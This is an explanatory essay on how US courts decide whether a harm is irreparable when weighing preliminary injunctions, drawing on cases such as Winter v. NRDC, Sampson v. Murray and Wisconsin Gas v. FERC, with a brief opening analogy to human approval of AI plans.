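# Irreparable Harm in Injunction Law as a Test of What Money Cannot Undo

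## What is a preliminary injunction, and why does it turn on irreparable harm?

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made before trial, that forbids or requires some conduct until the court decides the case. In the United States, a judge will usually grant one only if the plaintiff (the person suing) would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that the court's final judgment could not repair. Most final judgments award money, so the judge usually has to decide whether money paid later could repair the harm. Judges have been deciding this for a few centuries, and people who must approve an AI system's plan before it acts face a similar question.

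A woman says her mother left her a house, but her brother holds the deed and has hired a crew to demolish it on Monday so he can build flats on the plot. The trial is eighteen months away. If the house is demolished and the sister then wins, the court can order her brother to pay damages, which is money a wrongdoer pays to compensate the victim for a loss. An appraiser can work out what the house would have sold for, but the court can't order her brother to hand over a house that no longer exists. So she asks a judge this week for an order that keeps the crew away.

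For the first few days she would need a temporary restraining order. Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*, a chapter for law students, reprints Rule 65, the federal rule on these orders. A federal judge can issue one without hearing from the brother, but only if sworn facts clearly show that "immediate and irreparable" injury will come before he can answer. The judge must write down why the injury is irreparable. The order lapses after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the brother agrees to a longer period. The next step is a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the brother and normally lasts until the case ends. A final, or permanent, injunction comes only after the court has settled the merits, meaning who is legally in the right.

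Until then the judge is partly guessing. In *Salinger v. Colting*, a 2010 dispute over an unauthorized sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*, the federal appeals court in New York warned trial judges that the merits are hard to predict so early. It quoted two law professors, Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh, who explained that the judge has little time to think and the lawyers have little time to write, while preparing a copyright trial generally takes many months. A wrong guess can hurt either side. If the judge refuses the order and the sister turns out to be the owner, she has lost her house. If the judge grants it and the brother turns out to be the owner, he has paid eighteen months of interest on a building loan for nothing. Rule 65 reduces the harm from the second mistake by requiring the plaintiff, unless it is the federal government, to post security (an injunction bond) to pay a defendant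 whom the court wrongly restrained.

A federal appeals court, in an opinion on the legal website Justia, said that relief before trial aims to ensure that whoever finally wins does not find the victory "valueless". It added that courts ordinarily refuse to give a plaintiff before trial what winning would bring. They try to preserve the last undisputed state of affairs, which here is a standing house. Irreparable harm matters so much at this stage because it determines how serious a mistaken refusal would be. If the final judgment can repair whatever happens in the meantime, the mistake does little harm and the judge can wait for the evidence. Otherwise, refusing the order may settle the case in the brother's favor before trial.

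### Law, equity and the preference for money

Courts ask whether money would be an adequate remedy largely because of an accident of English history. For centuries England had two sets of courts. The common-law courts mostly awarded damages. The Court of Chancery applied a body of principles called equity, and it could order a person to do something or to stop, and jail anyone who disobeyed. Chancery existed to fill gaps left by the common-law courts, so it stepped in only where the remedy "at law", usually damages, was inadequate.

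American judges inherited the rule that a court should grant an injunction only when damages would be inadequate. The rule dates from when separate courts handled law and equity. England merged the two systems in the 1870s and the US federal courts did so in 1938, so one judge can now award either remedy, but judges still apply the rule. Strictly, they are supposed to call a legal remedy adequate only when it is as complete and practical as what equity could offer, though they often forget this requirement.

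### The four factors

The modern federal test has four parts, and the Supreme Court set them out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), on Justia. The plaintiff must show:

1. likely success on the merits;
2. likely irreparable harm without the order;
3. a balance of hardships in the plaintiff's favor, comparing the harm from refusing the injunction with the harm from granting it;
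4. that the injunction is in the public interest.

In the sister's case, the first factor is whether she is likely to win the dispute over the will, and the second is whether the crew would cause her irreparable harm. The third weighs her loss against the harm of delay to her brother. The fourth, the public interest, hardly matters unless the house is in danger of collapsing into the street.

Most lower courts already considered these four factors, but as Morath notes in *A Mild Winter*, the Court did not endorse them as the test for a preliminary injunction until 2008. Its earlier opinions had relied on general principles. The justices did not explain in 2008 how the factors fit together, and courts still disagree about whether a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another.

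The four-factor test is secure. In *Starbucks v. McKinney*, decided in June 2024, the federal labor board argued that it should be able to get injunctions against employers by showing only that its legal theory was substantial and not frivolous. It sought them under a statute that lets judges grant whatever relief they deem "just and proper". Mann reports in *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute* that eight justices refused and held the board to the ordinary four factors. Justice Jackson agreed that the lower courts should apply that test, but thought her colleagues had ignored what Congress had said about labor disputes.

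### Sonar and whales: *Winter v. NRDC*

The Navy had been training with sonar off southern California for forty years when *Winter* began. Mid-frequency active sonar sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. The Navy considered it the only proven way to find modern diesel-electric submarines, which run almost silently on battery power. At least 37 species of marine mammals are found in the waters where the Navy trained.

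In February 2007 the Navy started a series of 14 exercises there. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to write a full environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy instead wrote a shorter assessment of 293 pages and concluded that the exercises would have no significant effect. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued along with several others.

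The two sides disagreed about the danger. The Navy said that no sonar injury to a marine mammal had been documented in the area in forty years. The plaintiffs cited mass strandings of whales elsewhere and the Navy's own assessment, which forecast 564 physical injuries and some 170,000 disturbances of behavior. Those estimates were deliberately cautious. Because beaked whales dive deep and are hard to study, the Navy's staff had counted every expected exposure of one as a physical injury.

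The trial judge first banned the sonar from the remaining exercises. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the ban too broad, so the judge replaced it with six conditions. The Navy challenged two of them. One required it to shut the sonar down whenever anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a ship, rather than the Navy's own limit of 200 yards. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75% during "surface ducting", when differences in water temperature make sound travel unusually far.

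Both lower courts had applied a Ninth Circuit rule under which a plaintiff with a strong case on the merits needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, called that rule too lenient. He reasoned that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy, which a court may award only on a clear showing that the plaintiff has a right to it. Plaintiffs must therefore show that irreparable injury is *likely* without the order, though he did not specify a numerical probability.

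Lawyers now cite the case for this threshold, but the threshold did not decide it. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", which would meet the threshold however it was worded. Roberts had some doubts about the finding, because the judge had not reconsidered how much harm would remain under the four conditions that the Navy no longer contested, one of which kept the sonar at least 12 miles from the coast. He also thought it relevant that the training was a long-standing activity rather than a new one with unknown effects. But he did not decide whether the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, because he concluded that they would lose even if they had.

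The plaintiffs lost on the balance of hardships and the public interest. Senior officers had sworn that crews could not train realistically under the two conditions. The wider shutdown circle covered more than a hundred times the area of the old one, and a single shutdown could waste several days of an exercise that takes days to build up. Because surface ducting is rare and unpredictable, Roberts reasoned that crews must practice in it whenever they get the chance. The Ninth Circuit had instead concluded from its rarity that reducing power would do little harm to training. Roberts wrote that the most serious possible injury to the plaintiffs was harm to an unknown number of the animals they study and observe, and he found that the safety of the fleet clearly outweighed it.

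The Ninth Circuit had also said that the Navy could return and ask for relief if the conditions left it unable to train enough sailors. Roberts replied that by then it might be too late, which is also an argument from irreparable harm, this time on the defendant's behalf. He then ruled out a permanent injunction on the same terms, even if the plaintiffs won, because their legal claim was that the Navy had to write a study, not that it had to stop using sonar.

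Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that the two conditions could not stand, largely because the trial judge had never explained why the Navy's sworn evidence was wrong. Breyer alone would have kept milder versions of both in force until the Navy finished its impact statement. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Souter, would have upheld the injunction. She thought the predicted harm was too large to dismiss lightly because 436 of the physical injuries would be to beaked whales, from a population that might number only 1,121.

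Ginsburg's other point was about timing. The Navy expected to complete the full statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise and too late to inform any of the exercises. Breyer, who voted against the injunction, accepted that once an agency has acted without the study, much of the harm that the Act is meant to prevent has already happened. Neither damages nor a later order to write the study can change what the Navy knew when it chose how to train. A majority of the Court could accept all of this and still let the exercises go ahead, so a plaintiff must show irreparable harm, but showing it is not enough to win the case.

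It is unclear how much the change from "possible" to "likely" mattered. Brown and Fazio (2010), two lawyers who work for environmental groups, argue that it changed very little. Their argument that the dictionary definitions of the two words overlap is unconvincing, because a one-in-fifty chance of rain is possible but not likely. Their better argument is that Ninth Circuit judges had in practice always required a strong showing of harm, whichever word they used. Morath counted environmental cases in the federal courts for three years before and after the decision and found that judges denied 51.5% of requests before it and 53.6% after. These figures are consistent with little change, but they are not conclusive. Morath also cites a practitioner's view that many environmental groups had stopped asking for preliminary injunctions, and if the weaker requests disappeared, the denial rate could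 have stayed steady even if the test became stricter.

### Two questions under one word

"Irreparable" covers two questions that judges often treat as one. One is whether damages can adequately remedy this kind of wrong at all. That question marks the old boundary between law and equity, and it matters as much at the end of a case as at the beginning. The law firm Skadden (2006) notes that a court considering a permanent injunction always asks it. The other is whether the final judgment can repair the harm the plaintiff will suffer while waiting for it. Vaughn, in *A Need for Clarity*, includes this timing question in the second factor of the preliminary injunction test, which Vaughn frames as injury to the plaintiff if the court does not act before trial.

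The two answers can differ. Suppose the brother has no demolition crew and only wants to live in the house until the trial. Money is still a poor substitute for the house, since courts have long treated every piece of land as unique, and a sister who wins will expect to get the house itself. But she can probably wait for the trial, because the final judgment can restore the house to her and compensate her with eighteen months' rent from her brother. She therefore has no strong claim to a preliminary injunction, even though damages alone would be inadequate. If the brother does have a demolition crew, damages are still inadequate, but she can't wait, because the final judgment couldn't restore a house that had already been demolished.

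Judges do not always keep the two questions apart. In the patent case *Rexnord, Inc. v. Laitram Corp* (1986, on Justia), a Wisconsin trial court quoted a formula from its appeals court, the Seventh Circuit. The first factor is whether the plaintiff has an "adequate remedy at law", which the judges explain as whether later damages or other legal relief could completely offset the interim harm. This explanation gives the calendar question the older question's name. Taken literally, the formula would mean that the sister has an adequate remedy in damages whenever her brother merely moves in, though no court would make her settle for money at the end.

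The judges in *Salinger* defined irreparable harm more carefully. They were applying *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case in which the Supreme Court had listed irreparable injury and the inadequacy of damages as separate requirements for a permanent injunction. In the text that Open Casebook reprints, they held that the harm that counts before trial is harm that nobody can remedy after the final decision, "whether by damages or a permanent injunction". Open Casebook's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* gives the usual short definition, harm that money cannot remedy. That definition is incomplete for a plaintiff who is waiting for trial, because a judgment can also order the defendant to give the thing back. A loss that money cannot make good may therefore still be reparable for the purposes of a preliminary injunction, provided that the thing itself will still exist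 when the judge makes the final decision.

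## Which harms do judges say money can repair, and which not?

Judges usually decide whether money could repair a harm by comparing it with the harms in earlier cases, which fall into established classes. Lost wages, ordinary business losses and late benefits usually count as compensable, meaning that a later payment would be an adequate remedy. The loss of a unique object, the disclosure of a secret, the ruin of a business, bodily injury and damage to the environment usually count as irreparable.

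Four conditions explain most of this sorting: the loss can be measured, money can buy a substitute, a court can make somebody pay, and the money comes in time. Suppose a delivery driver wrecks a plumber's van. A dealer can say what the van was worth, another van will do the same work, the driver's employer has insurance, and the plumber will not lose many jobs if the money arrives within a few days. When one of these conditions fails, damages leave some of the harm unrepaired.

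Whether a harm is irreparable does not depend on the size of the loss. Boudreaux (2025), in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, insists that "irreparable" does not mean big or important, and complains that some courts now read it that way. A company that loses $50 million and later collects all of it has suffered a compensable harm, while the burning of someone's only photograph of her father is irreparable, whatever the paper was worth. Boudreaux defines repair as a return to the condition before the injury. Courts are less strict in practice, since most judges would call the plumber fully compensated even though he ends up with a different van.

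### Lost pay, lost business and late benefits

The leading case on lost wages is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). Jeanne Murray had worked for about four months as a program analyst at the General Services Administration when, in May 1971, the agency told her it would dismiss her at the end of the month. It said she was unwilling to follow office procedure and accept direction. As a probationary employee, Murray had few rights against dismissal. If the agency was relying on events before it hired her, she had more, including the right to answer the charges first. Her lawyer had seen an internal memorandum that discussed her conduct in her previous job, at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She appealed to the Civil Service Commission and asked a federal judge to keep her in her job in the meantime, and the judge agreed.

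Six justices reversed that order. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable if the employee will eventually recover it. Murray would recover it if she won, because the Back Pay Act required the government to pay wrongly dismissed staff for their time off the payroll. She had also complained of humiliation and damage to her reputation. Rehnquist doubted that a procedural mistake would do much harm to a reputation, and thought a ruling making the agency follow its own rules would repair any harm it did.

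For the wages, three of the conditions plainly hold. A payslip measures the loss, money fully replaces lost wages, and the US Treasury can pay. The problem is timing. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Sampson v. Murray*, observed that many employees have little saved, and that a few weeks without income can leave them unable to buy food, pay the rent or see a doctor. The majority replied in a footnote that thin savings and trouble finding work are common to most dismissed employees, and so do not make the injury irreparable, however badly they affect a particular person. That may be a good reason not to issue thousands of injunctions to dismissed employees, but it does not show that back pay makes up for an eviction. The majority left room for an exception in a "genuinely extraordinary situation" but did not describe one.

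Justice Douglas, who also dissented, was more worried about Murray's reputation. He called employability the greatest asset that most people have, and he thought that being cleared later often fails to undo the damage of an accusation. If he was right, courts cannot put a dollar figure on this part of the harm, because nobody can list the employers who would have quietly turned her down. Neither he nor Rehnquist had evidence of what would happen to Murray herself.

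Late benefits are a harder test of the timing condition. The D.C. Circuit's *Thomas G. Davis v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp* (2009) arose from the bankruptcy of US Airways. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal body that insures private pensions, took over the pilots' pension plan and paid them estimated benefits while it worked out the exact amounts. In February 2008 it told 111 pilots that it had paid them too much. It wanted back an average of about $7,050 each from the 74 who had taken lump sums, which averaged more than $680,000. It proposed to withhold an average of about $60 a month from the other 37. The pilots thought the insurer had misread the pension statute and asked for an injunction against the collections until the court decided the case.

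The judges refused, partly because the pilots would get the money back if they won. The pilots argued that many of them were old and might not live to see a judgment. The court answered that they had cited no precedent for treating an economic loss as irreparable because the person might die, and it declined to set one. If a pilot died before the judgment, presumably only the estate would benefit. The ruling is easier to accept because the sums were modest. No pilot faced repaying more than 1.53% of a lump sum or losing more than a tenth of a monthly payment. But the judges did not rely on that, and their answer would be much harder to defend if the insurer had stopped the pensions altogether.

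Lawyers usually cite *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a 1985 D.C. Circuit decision, on ordinary business losses. The commission had barred gas pipelines from charging customers for the cost of gas that the customers had not taken. Three pipeline companies asked the court for a stay, which would suspend the new rules while they challenged them. The test for a stay is almost the same as for a preliminary injunction. The companies feared that their customers would now buy less. They might then have to pay producers for gas they could not sell, because their own supply contracts required them to take or pay for a minimum amount.

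The judges held that even a large financial loss is not irreparable if the plaintiff can probably recover the money later. They found several ways the pipelines could do this. Supply contracts often let a pipeline collect prepaid gas in later years. The companies had no evidence that any pipeline had ever forfeited a prepayment, and when the period for collecting the gas had run out, the two sides had renegotiated. The commission was also willing to consider letting pipelines recover the cost through their rates. None of this would have been an award of damages, but the judges accepted any reliable way of recovering the money. Different rules apply when the plaintiff cannot recover the money, for instance because the defendant is immune from suits for money.

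### Objects, secrets and businesses

Money cannot replace some property, even when the property has a known price. English judges were already protecting such property in 1735, in *Duke of Somerset v. Cookson*. Someone had dug up an antique silver altarpiece with a Greek inscription on the duke's manor, and a goldsmith had bought it. The duke asked the Court of Chancery to make the goldsmith hand it over undamaged. The goldsmith objected that the duke could sue him in the common-law courts instead, but the chancellor let the case go ahead. Any dealer could have valued the silver, but if the goldsmith had only had to pay that value, he could have melted the altarpiece down, and the duke could not have bought another.

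A secret is different because money cannot make people forget it once it is disclosed. In *Providence Journal v. FBI* (1979), a trial judge had ordered the FBI to give a newspaper records from an illegal bugging operation. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, suspended the order during the appeal because confidentiality would be gone for good once the newspaper had the documents. The newspaper later lost the appeal, but that ruling would have been of little use if it had already printed the records.

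The damage from a stolen trade secret is hard to measure because it depends on how many competitors learn the secret and what they do with it. Boudreaux, relying on law professor Douglas Laycock's survey of cases, lists trade secret theft among the areas where courts readily grant injunctions.

The destruction of a business is the main exception to the rule about commercial losses. The judges in *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* said that a recoverable loss of money can be irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the plaintiff's business. They did not explain why, and none of the pipelines had claimed that its survival was at risk. The Supreme Court had given a reason in *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), a dispute over a Long Island town's ban on topless dancing. The owners of several bars said that the ban would cost them a lot of trade and might bankrupt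 them. The justices upheld a preliminary injunction for two of the bars, reasoning that a final judgment in favor of a bankrupt bar might well be useless. An accountant can put a value on a bar, and someone may be able to pay it, but the money comes after the bar has closed and its staff and customers have gone elsewhere, too late to revive the business.

Goodwill, the readiness of customers to come back, is a milder version of the same loss. In *Tom Doherty Associates v. Saban Entertainment* (1995), a publisher complained that a television company had broken their contract by refusing to license the Power Rangers to it for children's books. The publisher wanted the characters to help it establish itself in that market. Lost sales of the Power Rangers books themselves would have been fairly easy to estimate, but nobody could say how many shops and parents would have gone on to buy the publisher's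 other titles. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that this loss was irreparable. Money could not repair it because it could not be measured, so the same argument does not work when a company loses a single contract with a known profit margin. Calling the lost contract "goodwill" should not change the result.

### Injury and death

Judges treat injury and death as the clearest cases of irreparable harm, even though courts award damages for both every day. A jury can always name a figure, but that figure does not measure the loss the way a dealer's price measures the value of a van, and the money cannot replace a leg or a father. In a case of death, the person who suffered the main loss does not even receive the payment.

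Money can also come too late to repair a harm, as *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984) shows. In 1975 a military transport plane built by Lockheed crashed while carrying orphans out of Saigon. The surviving children may have suffered brain damage, and they needed medical examinations to find out. Lockheed's liability for the cost of the examinations was already settled, but the rest of the case would take much longer. The D.C. Circuit upheld an order that made Lockheed pay for examinations immediately, because children who had to wait would miss the treatment that an early diagnosis made possible.

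The pilots relied on this decision in the pension case. The D.C. Circuit distinguished it because Lockheed's liability was no longer in dispute, so the children had been certain to win on that point. That difference is real, but it concerns the merits. The cases differ on irreparable harm because the children needed the money for something they could use only while they were young, and the pilots had not pointed to anything similar.

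### Damage to the environment

When judges call environmental damage irreparable, they usually quote the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), in which Justice White wrote that money can seldom make up for such damage, which often lasts for a long time or forever. Boudreaux repeats Laycock's explanation that damages cannot replace clean air or water, or a lost forest or species. Money fails mainly because these things have no substitute, but the loss is also usually hard to measure, because many of the people who suffer it have never paid for what they are losing.

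The plaintiffs in Amoco still lost. Two Alaska Native villages, Gambell and Stebbins, objected when the federal government leased tracts of the Bering Sea to oil companies. A statute required officials to evaluate how the use of public land would affect subsistence, the hunting and fishing that the villagers lived on. The trial judge thought the villages would probably succeed in showing that officials had violated this requirement, but refused an injunction because he found that exploratory drilling would not significantly restrict hunting or fishing. The Ninth Circuit reversed, saying that courts should presume irreparable damage whenever an agency fails to evaluate a project's environmental effects thoroughly.

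The justices rejected the presumption. They accepted that a sufficiently likely environmental injury will usually justify an injunction, but agreed with the trial judge that exploration was not at all likely to cause one. The serious danger was a major oil spill once the companies started production. Officials put the chance that this stage would ever begin at 13%, and the companies would need a separate approval first. On the other side, the companies had committed about $70 million to exploration that summer and would have had no way to recover it. (The Court also held that the statute did not apply so far offshore.)

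Even when a forest is irreplaceable, it is not obvious how much of it has to be at risk for the harm to count as irreparable. In the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the Forest Service planned to log 1,652 acres of a Montana forest where a fire had burned about 27,000 acres in 2007. An environmental group objected that its members hiked, hunted and skied there. The Forest Service answered that the logging would cover only 6% of the burned area, and that the members could enjoy the rest instead.

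The judges replied that this argument went too far, because it would mean that nobody could suffer irreparable harm from losing part of a forest as long as another part was still standing. They ordered an injunction after loggers had already finished about 49% of the work. Their reply shows that one acre does not always replace another, but it leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does. A skier who loses one burned slope out of sixteen has probably lost less than "irreparable" suggests. It would be clearer to call the loss real and lasting but partial, and then to weigh its size separately. The judges did something close to this when they compared the lost acres with the government's estimated loss from a delay, which was at most $16,000 if a logging company still bid for the work the following year.

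The plan included replanting, and new trees would eventually grow on those acres. Under Justice White's phrase about long duration, a harm can still count as irreparable even if nature will repair it, provided the repair takes far longer than the people affected can reasonably wait.

### Whose loss counts when animals die?

An animal cannot spend money, so a payment can't replace what it has lost, and killing animals therefore seems to be an irreparable harm. But animals generally cannot sue. The plaintiff is a person or an organization and has to show a loss of its own, such as the chance to study or watch the animals. Woodward (2010), in *The Scope of "Plaintiffs' Harm" in Environmental Preliminary Injunctions*, asks whether the judge should then count the harm to the people, the harm to the animals, or both.

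Woodward found that courts had never settled whether to count the injury to the animals or only the loss to the human plaintiffs. Most courts considered the injury to the animals directly, and often ignored the plaintiffs once the plaintiffs had established a right to sue. A few trial judges in Washington, D.C. counted only the human loss. In a 2003 case about mute swans, one of these judges considered how far the plaintiffs would lose their ability to view, study and appreciate the birds.

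The choice usually affects how heavily the harm weighs more than whether it counts as irreparable. In a 1998 case over an organized bison hunt, another Washington judge considered only the people and still granted a preliminary injunction. The judge reasoned that seeing the hunt, or even thinking about it, would cause the plaintiffs an aesthetic injury that damages could not compensate. So a purely human loss can be irreparable. But an observer's disappointment weighs much less against a costly construction project than an animal's death does, and Woodward expects the harm to be outweighed much more often when plaintiffs may rely only on the observer's loss.

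In the sonar case, Chief Justice Roberts described the animals at risk as ones that the plaintiffs "study and observe". Woodward infers that the majority counted only the human loss without saying so, and contrasts this with the opinions of Justices Breyer and Ginsburg, who discussed injuries to the animals themselves. That reading is reasonable, but Roberts never said that harm to the whales was irrelevant or criticized the lower courts for considering it. Woodward also suggests that the majority may have wanted to avoid controversy, but there is no direct evidence of this.

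The likely destruction of a whole species counts as irreparable harm. In a 1976 case about the Devil's Hole pupfish, the Supreme Court accepted that losing the fish would irreparably injure the United States. Woodward describes the law as unclear when the threat is to less than a whole species. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several of the Rocky Mountain states, agreed in 2003 that plaintiffs did not have to show harm to a threatened species as a whole. Judges who do require a threat to the whole species are treating its members as interchangeable, much as the Forest Service treated the acres in Montana. That makes some sense when the person harmed is a birdwatcher, who can look at another bird, but not when the harm considered is the bird's own.

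Damages can be easy to calculate and still be inadequate, as they may be when a pet is harmed. According to Woodward, when someone injures or kills another person's pet, the owner in most states can recover only the animal's market value, which might be twenty dollars for a kitten. That amount leaves out the owner's attachment and anything the kitten had at stake, so an owner who asked a judge to stop someone from killing it could fairly say that damages would be inadequate.

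### What the plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff must show that the irreparable harm she names is coming. According to *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the harm must be actual rather than theoretical, imminent, and a direct result of the conduct she wants to stop. She needs proof either that the harm has happened before and is likely to happen again, or that it is certain to happen soon. The judges, who turned down the gas pipelines' request, published their opinion partly to warn other lawyers, because they were tired of receiving requests without evidence.

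The pipelines' argument depended on five things all happening, and it failed at nearly every step. Their customers would have to cut their purchases sharply, and the pipelines would have to be unable to sell the gas to anyone else. The pipelines would then have to owe their suppliers money, fail to collect the prepaid gas in later years, and fail to recover the cost any other way. Even if each step independently had an even chance, the chance of all five would be only about 3%. The companies offered no evidence for the first step, and one conceded that a customer was taking more gas than its contract had required.

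The challengers also failed to show that the new rules would cause the harms they feared. They feared that suppliers would stop dealing with them, but they could not name a supplier who had said so, and the judges thought it would be extremely hard to trace such a refusal to the rules. They also feared that demand would swing widely, but the judges pointed out that demand for gas already swings with the weather and the price of other fuels.

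The opinion is less clear about how likely the harm must be. One passage requires a "certain and great" injury, while another requires a "likely" one, the standard *Winter* later adopted. The word "great" is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of irreparable, and is better understood as a warning against bringing trivial cases.

A person seeking an injunction must prove irreparable harm with evidence about the harm itself. In Murray's case, the trial judge had heard no witnesses on it, and Murray's sworn statement described her job and her dismissal without mentioning any loss she would suffer. The government had refused to produce the official who dismissed her, and a judge may sometimes hold such a refusal against a party. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that his testimony would have concerned the reasons for the dismissal, which went to the merits, so Murray still had to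 prove irreparable injury separately.

Environmental plaintiffs have tried to shorten this step by arguing that a badly informed decision is itself a harm. The Supreme Court ruled out the simplest version of this argument when it rejected the Ninth Circuit's presumption in the Alaska case. Two years later the First Circuit accepted a more careful version. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the court held that approving a project without properly studying its effects puts the environment at risk, because the project becomes harder to stop later, and that a trial judge should take that risk into account as potentially irreparable.

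This can be reconciled with the Alaska case, because officials there kept real control over each later stage. But it depends on a factual claim about momentum, which a plaintiff ought to be able to support with evidence, such as the contracts an agency will sign or the money it will spend before the study is ready. Other judges have been stricter. In the same year, the Second Circuit considered a plan to dump dredged material in Long Island Sound. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Town of Huntington v. Marsh* (1989), the court held that the lack of an adequate impact statement did not justify an injunction unless the plaintiffs showed actual or threatened injury at the site.

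Judges treat defendants' forecasts similarly. In the Montana case, the Forest Service warned that a delay would significantly increase the chance of receiving no bids for the timber, which could cost it $70,000. The Ninth Circuit replied that a rise from almost no chance to 10% would count as significant, and that a 10% chance of losing $70,000 is equivalent to losing only $7,000. Judges rarely put numbers on their doubts like this. They seem to find it easier when the loss is a sum of money, and nobody in the case tried to calculate an expected loss for the forest.

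Judge Mosman, who agreed with the result, thought that trial judges are much better placed to predict harm than to predict who will win. Both sides in the Montana case accepted that the loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres without an injunction, and they disagreed only about what that would do to the forest. He was probably right about cases like this, where the plaintiff objects to a definite act on a set date. Harm was harder to predict in the pipelines' case because it depended on how other companies would react. Courts have also presumed harm from violations of constitutional or intellectual property rights, which makes it easier to establish. Waiting too long to sue makes it harder, because the harm looks less urgent.

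The table shows how judges usually classify each harm and which condition is most often in doubt. A plaintiff who claims any of these harms can still lose for lack of proof.

| Harm | Usual classification | Condition that fails or is weakest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | Compensable | Payment in time is doubtful | Back pay covers the sum, but may come after an eviction |
| Ordinary business loss | Compensable | None | The company can recover the money later |
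| Delayed benefits | Compensable | Payment in time is doubtful | An elderly claimant may die first |
| Loss of a unique thing | Irreparable | A substitute | It may have a price, but there is no second one to buy |
| Disclosure of a secret | Irreparable | A substitute, and often measurement | Nobody can make other people forget it |
| Destruction of a business | Irreparable | Payment in time | The money arrives after the business has closed |
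| Loss of goodwill | Irreparable if no one can estimate it | Measurement | Nobody knows which customers would have come back |
| Injury or death | Irreparable | A substitute and measurement, sometimes payment in time | Money cannot replace a life or a limb, and late treatment may not work |
| Environmental damage | Irreparable if likely | A substitute, and often measurement | Recovery is impossible or takes very long |
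| Killing of animals | Irreparable, though courts differ on whose loss counts | A substitute | Payment cannot reach the animal, and may not replace what an observer has lost |

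## When is the loss of money itself irreparable?

Sometimes a loss can be measured exactly but is still irreparable because no court can make anyone pay for it. Suppose a roofer's careless work is about to let rain into a dealer's warehouse and ruin $80,000 worth of furniture. If the roofer has only $5,000 in the bank and no insurance, the dealer can win a judgment for the full $80,000 but collect only $5,000. Lawyers call a wrongdoer like this judgment-proof.

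American judges accept in principle that a loss of money can be irreparable. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser* (1984), the Seventh Circuit listed several reasons why damages might be inadequate for a plaintiff who has to wait for trial, including that the defendant might become insolvent before the plaintiff could collect. In *Preliminary Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, Jarosz, Contreras and Vigil (2023) propose defining a patent owner's harm as irreparable only if adequate compensation is unlikely to be paid.

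They complain that judges often skip the question. Their example is a dispute between Olaplex and L'Oréal over a patented method for bleaching hair. In 2019 a trial judge granted Olaplex a preliminary injunction on evidence of "monetary harm, and reputational harm", without asking whether damages could later make Olaplex whole. L'Oréal, one of the world's largest cosmetics companies, could presumably have paid them. The reputational harm may have been hard to measure, but the judge did not explain why the monetary harm was irreparable.

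### Defendants who cannot pay

A plaintiff who argues that it will be unable to collect damages from the defendant needs evidence. Almost any company could go bankrupt within two years, and if that possibility were enough, almost every contract dispute would justify an injunction. Unpaid bills, missed interest payments or a plan to move assets abroad would be better evidence.

The kind of order the plaintiff wants also matters. Before the rain comes in, the furniture dealer could ask for an order that stops the roofer from working on the building, and the roofer's inability to pay damages would be a good reason to grant it. Once the rain has come in, the dealer has only a claim for money, and the useful order would stop the roofer from spending the last $5,000. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't make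 that order before judgment.

The defendant in that case was a Mexican company that built toll roads. Investment funds had bought about $75 million of its notes, and it had stopped paying interest. It was planning to give its main remaining asset to its Mexican creditors, which would probably have left the funds with a worthless judgment. Five justices still held that the trial judge could not freeze the asset, because the English Court of Chancery had not protected ordinary creditors in this way in 1789, when Congress gave federal courts their equity powers. They also worried about creditors using unproven claims to tie up a struggling company. The four dissenters would have let the remedy develop, as it had in England, where judges have frozen defendants' assets before trial since 1975.

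Plaintiffs who claim a right to a particular fund are an exception. In *Deckert v. Independence Shares* (1940), investors said a company had fraudulently sold them savings plans and was now insolvent. The Supreme Court upheld an order that kept a bank from paying out money it held for the company, because a judgment against the company alone would have been inadequate. The difference between the two cases is mostly historical, since the toll road investors faced at least as serious a risk of never collecting.

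### Governments that courts cannot order to pay

The US Treasury can pay almost any judgment, but sovereign immunity bars suits for money against a government that has not consented to them. Congress has consented to many kinds of suit, and Justice Jackson described two of the most important in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies, but only for relief "other than money damages". The Tucker Act allows claims for money based on a contract with the government and sends them to the Court of Federal Claims.

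A business that obeys an invalid federal regulation usually can't recover what it spent under either statute. Suppose an agency orders bakeries to change their labels, and one bakery spends $12,000 on new packaging before a judge strikes the rule down. The bakery can't use the Tucker Act because it has no contract with the government, and under the Administrative Procedure Act it can get the rule set aside but can't get its $12,000 back. For this reason, Justice Scalia wrote in a 1994 mine-safety case that complying with a rule later held invalid almost always causes irreparable harm. Only Justice Thomas joined that opinion, but lower courts have often quoted it.

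The Supreme Court came close to the same view in 2021, when landlords challenged a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic. Six justices thought the ban threatened irreparable harm because it deprived landlords of rent with "no guarantee of eventual recovery". Both problems were present, since many tenants had no money to pay the rent they owed and the government did not owe it.

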